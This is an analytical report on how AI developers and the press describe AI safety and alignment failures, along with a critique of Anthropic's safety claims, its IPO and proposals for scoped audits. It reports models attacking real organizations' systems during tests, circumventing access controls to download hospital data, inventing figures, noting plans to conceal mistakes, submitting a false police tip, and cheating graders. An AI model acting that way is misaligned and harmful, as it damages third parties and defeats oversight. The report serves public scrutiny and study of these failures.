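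The Decoder accurately reported that Anthropic blamed human error, not misalignment. Anthropic argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. The open connection explained how the models reached those systems, but not why they kept attacking despite signs that the systems were real. To explain the continued attacks, Anthropic relied on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. The Record noted at the time that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning to be a poor guide to how a model makes decisions.

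Anthropic withdrew its explanation in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Summerfield and colleagues had warned that researchers who read a model's written reasoning too literally may find scheming in it. Anthropic had also read Claude's reasoning too literally, but drew a reassuring conclusion from it.

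The new explanation rested partly on an experiment in which researchers reran the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of the models, mostly kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

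Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards evidence that let them continue, and that they had acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. By this account, the models were misaligned in the everyday sense but not the strict one.

*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, The Next Web's article on the September report, said that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". That was roughly Anthropic's position in July, which it had just retracted in the September report. The article was right that no model had decided to break out.

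These incidents also weaken the role-play defence. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but this did not lessen the harm to the organizations whose systems it affected.

### "Rogue" as a label for every failure

In September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, used the same adjective for all of them. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has escaped control and is pursuing its own ends. Some of the disclosed behaviour fits that description much better than the rest:

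| Developer | What the model did | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left itself notes during training to feel "no obligation to be subservient" | Possible bad goals |
| OpenAI | Left itself notes on concealing its mistakes | Deception |
| OpenAI | Invented earnings figures that it had failed to find | Unreliability, after an unauthorized search |
| OpenAI | Got round a government website's access controls to download hospital data | Over-persistence |
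| Anthropic | Sent police a false tip while trying out tasks on random web pages | Poor judgement |

The first case was the most disturbing to read about, and the rest of Forlini's headline came from it. It occurred 27 times during the training of an unreleased model. An OpenAI researcher called that relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The hospital data, which OpenAI disclosed in October, came from a real website. Because both headlines used the word "rogue", readers could not have told from it which case had affected anyone outside the company.

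Forlini's definition of misalignment also changed. In September it meant that agents "pursue unintended objectives". In October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), it meant that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. By the second definition, a model that writes 600 words when someone asks for 500 is misaligned. But that article also contains one of the better explanations of over-persistence. The model that took the hospital data questioned in its reasoning whether its actions were ethical, then went ahead. An automatic grader marked some of its responses correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that training probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating whenever the scoring program failed to notice it. A model trained this way could learn to ignore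 restrictions without wanting to rebel.

By October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most of them months old, and had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity". TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) presented the notifications as a sign of a growing problem. But the number of notifications can rise because agents are behaving worse or because the company is searching its records more thoroughly. If OpenAI had never looked, it would have had nothing to report, and Florida would have had less to cite against it in court.

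A false tip from an Anthropic model got the most colourful coverage. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. The site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

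CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), a Reuters story, has an accurate headline. The text calls the model "a rogue AI", but also reports that its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, and did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The model may therefore have followed its instructions literally while doing something any sensible person would know was wrong. Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, wrote that it "posed as someone with information", and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, used similar words. This describes the message fairly, but implies that the model intended to fool the police. It seems at least as likely that the model entered plausible text because it had set itself the task of completing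 a form.

The police used the word "unacceptable" only for Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The page title of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applied it to the "rogue behavior" instead, which moved the blame from the company to its software. Talk of rogue AI can make developers' own lapses less visible, even though it sounds hostile to them.

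Developers have their own preferred words. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the false tip and several other cases as having "minimal real-world impact". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, avoided "rogue" and reported Anthropic's term for most of the behaviour, "persistence", which means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The term doesn't fit the false tip very well, since no restriction kept the model from using the form.

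Calling the behaviour "persistence" may make it sound better than it is, because persistence is a virtue in people. Mowshowitz, discussing similar conduct by OpenAI's models, calls circumventing restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". On this view, over-persistence is a form of misalignment rather than a milder alternative to it, because an agent that will do anything to finish its job is dangerous even if it has no other goals. The distinction between over-persistence and hidden goals still matters for choosing a remedy. Changing the rewards used in training may fix over-persistence, but a model with hidden goals could learn to look well behaved under the new rewards too.

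How well staged tests predict real incidents remains uncertain. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did, and the right and wrong objectives shifted its performance in opposite directions. Staged tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as critics of the blackmail study suspected. But Anthropic's audits before release had erred in the other direction, missing the misalignment that the company later found in its cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

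## Anthropic's claim to be a safety company

"Safe" can also describe a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company on his personal website as "dedicated to building AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe". On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared that it "is not a safe AI company". The coalition did not define the phrase, which could mean at least four things.

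### Four meanings of "safe company"

| What "safe company" may mean | In Anthropic's favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Its models behave well | Its newest models cheat less than most rivals' models | Its models entered real organizations' systems during tests |
| It researches the risks of AI | It publishes studies of its own models' worst behaviour | Studying a risk may not reduce it |
| It keeps its commitments | It gave outside evaluators permanent access | It dropped a pledge to slow or stop on its own |
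| Its existence lowers the overall risk from AI | Amodei says rivals copy its practices | Amodei admits that its lead speeds up the field |

A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might do excellent research on deception and still sell a deceptive model, or keep every promise because it promised very little.

The second meaning is the easiest to satisfy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and by that standard Anthropic does a lot of it. But a project can meet that standard and still fail. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks that today's models pose little risk but that the company is not clearly on track to solve alignment for much more capable ones. The article calls this troubling from a company that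 markets itself as the safety lab. Hubinger's two views are at least consistent, because one is about current models and the other is about whether the research will succeed in time. Anthropic had also acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe.

### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in detail, in an exchange that began with a leaked bill. The company had shared draft federal legislation on AI safety with a few congressional offices, and someone passed a version to the press. Critics objected that it would override a lot of state law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put proposals the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its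 Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the central objection.

So did Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine reasons for doubt, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out. Four were about speed and scale:

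- a team designing its own chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks
- heavy spending on accelerating AI research

Two were about Anthropic's safety rules, including the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards more capable models will need. The rest were about its public conduct: the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed its models' intrusions into real systems on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

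Amodei answered on 21 October with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its biology filters were so strict that competitors sometimes used them as a selling point against it. The list also included its dispute with the Pentagon, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, its long risk reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

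Amodei called the four items on Calvin's list about speed and scale ordinary business that predated his September call for the industry to slow down. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the three items about public conduct better, and took responsibility for them. He thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

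This is a better defence than most companies offer, because a company that cared only about its image would have little reason to give up a commercial lead. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and does not think they were schemes, but he suspects that other considerations forced several of them. The list also covers several different properties, and none of its nine items is direct evidence that Claude has good goals. Strict biology filters and the delay to Mythos are evidence of misuse resistance, and the risk reports are evidence of openness. Export controls affect which countries get powerful AI, and a gift of stock doesn't make any model safer.

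### The revised scaling policy

Calvin's most serious charge about commitments is that the February revision abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on models Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

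The best argument for that flexibility is that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* discussed this argument and described a vicious cycle in which one company loosens its commitments and AI development speeds up, giving every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. A unilateral pause might indeed achieve very little, but if every developer reasons this way, none will ever pause.

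Revising a promise is also different from breaking it. Anthropic changed its policy before any model had forced it to stop, and it published the new version. But the old pledge was valuable because it was supposed to bind the company later, when stopping would be expensive. If a company can remove such a pledge once competition makes it inconvenient, outsiders should give less weight to the next one. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". That may be sincere, but the statement doesn't specify what test result would trigger a stop or who outside the company could check.

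Heidy Khlaaf, whose distinction between alignment and safety appeared earlier, criticised the revision for a different reason. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf saw the revision as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Calvin wanted the old pledge back, whereas Khlaaf thought it had addressed the wrong harms.

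Anthropic has made at least one new commitment that outsiders can observe. Nolan (2026) reported the promise in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work. Evaluators can report problems, which makes it harder for the company to hide them, but they can't halt a training run, so the arrangement doesn't replace a pledge to stop.

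### Whether Anthropic lowers the overall risk

Amodei's main defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that a careful company at the front of the field can reduce the risk from everyone's AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls this the "race to the top", and his argument doesn't depend on any single promise. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good staff. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice.

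He is also frank about the cost. The strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Let *R*₀ be the risk of catastrophe in a world without Anthropic. Suppose that Anthropic's example multiplies this risk by *a*, which is less than 1, and that the extra speed multiplies it by *b*, which is greater than 1. The risk with Anthropic is then

*R* = *R*₀ × *a* × *b*

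and the company lowers overall risk only if *ab* is less than 1. If its example cuts the risk by 20% and the extra speed raises it by 20%, the result is a 4% reduction. If the extra speed raises it by 30%, the result is a 4% increase. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones nearly precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

There is some indirect evidence of a race to the top. Amodei notes that after Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry, though the government may have had its own reasons. On the other side, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. Fortune (2026) reported his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no rival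 would be as responsible. Amodei rejects that description, and writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The remark about second place makes his denial harder to accept, although he admitted that Anthropic could have handled it better.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But Soares is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei could reply that he is trying to, since the November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside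 audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Soares and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how much effort is enough.

Even if Anthropic lowers the overall risk, that would not make the company safe in an engineer's sense. It might slightly reduce a large danger and still be one of the main sources of that danger.

### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, five days after Amodei's reply to Calvin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported its warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with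 15,600 in Meta's filing. ABC News put the length in its headline, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

The number of words is poor evidence of either danger or candour. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and quantum computers are not considered a threat to human survival. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since a warning can help their defence if shareholders later sue for fraud. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and came to nearly the opposite view from Mills. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two accounts are compatible, because even a brief warning of extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus.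 But people who read only the headlines might think that all 90 pages were about human extinction.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The description of the filing is fair, but it is a weak criticism of Anthropic because a prospectus is written for investors, and the company's risk reports cover some of the dangers to the public.

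Anthropic also treats its reputation for safety as a business risk. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warns that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The government might investigate it, disfavor it when awarding contracts, or refuse visas to its staff. Anthropic expects to keep speaking out anyway, which supports Amodei's claim that its advocacy has downsides for the company.

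In the document, Anthropic uses speed as well as safety as a selling point. By Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. It will not slow down on its own, because it thinks limits have to apply to the whole industry. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits, since a company can want a rule that binds everyone and still compete hard until there is one. But an investor and a legislator could form very different ideas of what Anthropic plans to do.

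### The letter from five states

Officials in five states run by Democrats (Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico) noticed the same tension. In a letter to Amodei and the board, they asked Anthropic to settle three matters before its shares began trading. *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, summarises the requests.

The officials first wanted to know how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it had warned about. Their examples were loss of human control, blackmail by AI models and unauthorized access to real systems. These are not equally well established, since Anthropic's models have entered real systems without permission, but the known blackmail happened in a staged test.

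The officials also wanted shareholders to have more power. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors. Anthropic has argued that this structure protects its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure. The officials replied that it leaves public shareholders with almost no influence, and asked for an end date for the founders' special rights and more information about how the trust works. It isn't obvious that giving shareholders more power would make the company safer. They could use it to demand faster releases, and a pension fund's interest in accountability differs from the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

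The officials' last request was the most useful for testing a claim about safety. They asked for public reports on how delaying a model release would affect revenue, cash flow, the company's ability to pay its debts, and profit. Anthropic's willingness to delay is much less reliable if a three-month delay would leave it unable to pay for computing power than if it would only reduce profits. Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called the requests a bare minimum that should apply to every AI company.

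New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The IPO went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, a record.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence declaration, appeared the day before the sale. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, organised it. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such AI and that it could put too much power in too few hands. It also alleges that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges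 and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the supporting charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

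Amodei's October post, written in answer to Calvin four weeks before the statement, had already addressed many of the same points. The charge about pledges is true of the February revision, but "quietly" is unfair, since the press covered the change at the time and Khlaaf called it a "strategic announcement". The prospectus supports the charge about racing, as does METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The charge about lobbying conflicts with Amodei's account of SB 53, but the two may concern different bills. Amodei openly describes using a reputation for safety to attract employees as part of how the race to the top works. He and the signatories disagree about whether Anthropic deserves that reputation.

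All of these charges concern Anthropic's promises and its effect on the world, not whether Claude invents facts, helps criminals or has dangerous goals. Someone who saw only "not a safe AI company" could easily conclude that Claude was unsafe to use, much as someone who saw only "best-aligned" could conclude that Claude Mythos Preview was harmless. The signatories included David Krueger, who wrote the history of "alignment" and "safety" discussed at the start.

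The coalition's breadth makes it harder to say what "safe" meant. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They included Nobel laureates, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that its members "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world. Verdon presumably does not object to Anthropic's speed, so for some signatories the complaint must be mainly about power. Several also run or helped found other AI companies, which gives them an interest in a competitor's reputation but doesn't make them wrong.

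### What a company grade measures

Two other signatories were Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2025 edition.

There is no contradiction here, because the index mostly measured whether a company studies risks, makes commitments and tells people about them. A panel of outside experts graded seven companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and the institute combined the grades. Much of the evidence was about policies and disclosures. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep extremely capable AI under control, which is the area closest to the fears behind the MisAnthropic Statement.

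A company can therefore truthfully advertise that independent experts ranked it first for safety even when those experts thought nobody had an adequate plan for the worst risk. The ranking could still help someone choosing an employer or a supplier, because it compares the companies that exist, but a government can't use it to judge whether the best of them is good enough. The index also gives marks for publication, so a company that weakened an excellent safety framework might lose marks that a company without a framework would never have earned.

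### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines have mostly decided that boasting of fewer crashes than their competitors is bad for business, because it reminds passengers that planes crash. Gioino (2026) applies this lesson to an Anthropic advertisement that raised the question of whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman of OpenAI first took the advertisement for satire. Gioino argues that ordinary viewers came away thinking that every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing about a dystopia, rather than remembering Anthropic as the one company willing to face the risks honestly.

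If that is right, safety branding can cause distrust as well as overtrust, by making people suspicious of careful and careless developers alike. But airlines can keep quiet about safety because regulators certify their planes and investigate their crashes, and passengers assume that any airline allowed to fly is safe enough. AI developers have no comparable system. The race to the top also depends on publicity, since rivals will copy a practice only if recruits or customers notice who has it. Anthropic therefore could not stop talking about safety without giving up part of its strategy.

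## Proposals for claims that state their scope and evidence

A company that wants to keep talking about safety could say more precisely what it means. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly lists of what a developer or auditor should write down next to a claim.

### Whether "safe" means anything without a specification

Before certifying a steel rod, an engineer needs to know what load it will carry, for how long and at what temperature. A test can then show whether the rod stays within set limits under those conditions. A rod that is strong enough for a garden shed may be too weak for a crane. If nobody states the load, the test has no pass mark, and a builder learns nothing useful from the claim that the rod is safe.

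Some people apply this argument to language models. Developers offer chatbots for almost any purpose, and nobody has a full list of what a chatbot must and must not do. Testers can look for known faults, but there is no agreed standard for passing. On the strictest version of the argument, nobody can meaningfully call such a model safe, or even partly safe.

One reply is that the rod would hold the same load without a written standard, just as a grizzly bear is dangerous without one. People also recognize many harms that no document lists. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to make a model do something terrible and fail, they have learned something about the model, even if they never defined "terrible". In practice, a general-purpose chatbot also has more uses than anyone can list, and a developer with a written requirement may train the model to meet its wording but miss its purpose.

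These replies refute the strict version but not a weaker one about claims rather than models. A model can be safe without anyone knowing it, but a person who says it is safe should be able to say what would have counted as unsafe. A scoped claim meets this requirement by specifying the property, system version, conditions, threshold, evidence and limits. Specifying the property would by itself prevent many misunderstandings, because "safe" and "aligned" together have at least five common meanings.

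### Audit cards

It is hard to interpret a test result without knowing who ran the test and on what terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a form for recording this. The auditor fills in six entries:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date
- how they tested it, and what the scores mean
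- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

The auditor also gives the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind these choices. The entry on selection and payment matters most for a case like Evolv's. The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design a test of its scanner and then advertised the test as fully independent. A truthful audit card would have disclosed any such role.

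To find out how much of this information people already publish, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, dated from 2023 to early 2025. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the six entries and for its treatment of reasons, assumptions and limitations. The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Among the six entries, reports did best on what the auditors had tested (1.25) and worst on how the auditors were selected and paid (0.15). Only seven reports specified the auditors' access or resources. Only three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly concerned the people recruited for comparison with the model, not the auditors. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, although developers often change their models.

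Practice varied even within Google DeepMind, where four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies examined, only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the audit and only two for disclosure of the auditors' access.

These scores measure how fully a report describes an audit, not how good the audit was. A report could get full marks for its entry on review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

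### STREAM and how recent reports scored

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject in much more detail. It lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that follows it states the exact model version, the number of questions, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get round them, and the score with a margin of error. The developer also reports how human experts did on the same questions, or explains why it didn't compare them.

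Other criteria are about the conclusion. To meet them, the developer states what score would have shown that a dangerous ability was present or absent, and whether it chose that score before running the test. It also states what evidence could have overturned its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about them.

McCaslin and colleagues supply sample wording for each criterion. In one example, an invented developer explains what a test score could show before readers see it. The developer says that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because a multiple-choice test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model can do it, and would call for more tests.

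*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. The remaining seven were not met by any report.

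Individual tests scored lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would have falsified its conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made much the same complaint about the companies' reasoning, and these scores make it specific enough for a company to act on.

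Some omissions greatly changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison would worry a biosecurity official, while the first, though also accurate, would not.

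The review covered three reports, all written before STREAM existed, so it can't show whether the standard improves reporting. The review's three authors had helped write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any disagreements. A high score would not mean that a model was safe, because a developer can comply with STREAM while reporting a badly flawed test, as long as readers have the information to see the flaws.

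### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that links each important piece of evidence to a claim, and the claims to a conclusion about safety. It is meant to show how the developer reasoned from the facts about a test to its conclusion, which can be unclear even to a reader who has all the facts. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long written safety cases.

Suppose that a developer wants to conclude that its chatbot, as offered on its website, won't give a beginner serious help in making a nerve agent. It might rest this on three claims:

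1. A filter blocks nearly all such requests.
2. Staff notice people who get past the filter, and ban them before they learn enough.
3. Thieves can't copy the model and run it without the filter.

The evidence might be an attack test for the first claim, monitoring records for the second and a security audit for the third. A critic can then dispute a single step. For example, they might accept the attack test but object that the case doesn't cover someone who spreads questions over many accounts.

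Anyone making the argument also has to explain how the claims combine. If the conclusion needs all three to be true, and each is independently 95% likely, the conclusion is only about 86% likely (0.95³). With the same evidence, if any one claim would be enough, the chance that all three are false is 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). The second figure is probably far too optimistic, because real safeguards are rarely independent. For example, a trick that gets past the filter may also fool the staff.

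McCaslin and colleagues think a model report doesn't need a full safety case, but they consider safety cases an excellent example of how to connect evidence with conclusions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which sets out a chain of numbered claims, has some of the same advantages. For example, Mowshowitz could reject the claim that Anthropic's list of dangers was sufficient and still agree with the overall rating.

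### Levels of assurance

A safety case written by the developer is still the developer's own account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that tell readers how closely an outside auditor has checked a company's claims:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What an auditor might conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
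| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
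| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks most or all of any safety case. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and some contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

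The levels would have made some earlier disputes clearer. When a company says that outsiders tested its model, a reader would know from the level whether the testers spent three weeks sending it prompts or a year reading internal records.

An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, but not which property they examined. One of the proposal's four kinds of risk, unintended behaviour, covers both systems that pursue the wrong goal and systems that perform unreliably. An announcement that a model had "passed a level 2 audit" could therefore refer to alignment, reliability or something else. Customers might read the number as a general mark of quality, as shoppers did with the WebTrust seal. The audit's conclusion has to name the property as well as the level.

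Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, findings from an audit of a chatbot with its filters on would lapse if the company removed a filter. This would fill the gap that the audit-card team found in all 20 reports it examined.

### An announcement rewritten

Suppose that an invented company launches a chatbot, Larch 2.1, with the words "Our model is safe and aligned". Behind the announcement are four sets of tests. All of them used Larch 2.1 as sold to the public, in English, with its filters on, and the company chose each threshold beforehand. The announcement could be replaced by four scoped claims:

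| | Content moderation | Misuse resistance | Reliability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Gives self-harm methods to fewer than 0.5% of people who ask | Helps fewer than 10% of skilled attackers commit bank fraud | Answers at least 90% of common questions about medicines correctly | Hides unauthorized actions in fewer than 0.2% of office tasks |
| Conditions | 1,000 single requests, drawn at random from real ones | 50 paid attackers with ten hours each | 500 questions written by pharmacists | 2,000 simulated tasks with email and files |
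| Tester | The company | A firm that the company paid | A university hospital | An unpaid outside laboratory |
| Result | 0 failures | 2 attackers succeeded | 470 right answers (94%) | 0 cases found |
| True rate, at 95% confidence | Below 0.3% | Below 12% | Above 92% | Below 0.15% |
| Threshold met? | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes, in simulation |
| Limits | No long conversations | No other crimes | No tests with patients | The model may have recognized the test |
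| What would refute it | 10 failures in a fresh 1,000 | 10 successes by a fresh 50 attackers | Fewer than 435 right in a fresh 500 | A rate above 0.2% in records of real work |

The second column is a problem for the company because it can't yet claim a rate below 10%. Only 4% of the attackers succeeded, but with just 50 attackers, the true rate could be as high as 12%. The original announcement didn't mention this. If the company hired 100 attackers and four succeeded, it could make the claim.

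The numbers in the last row allow for chance variation. If the model gave self-harm methods to 0.5% of people who asked, a new test of 1,000 requests would produce about five failures on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was higher.

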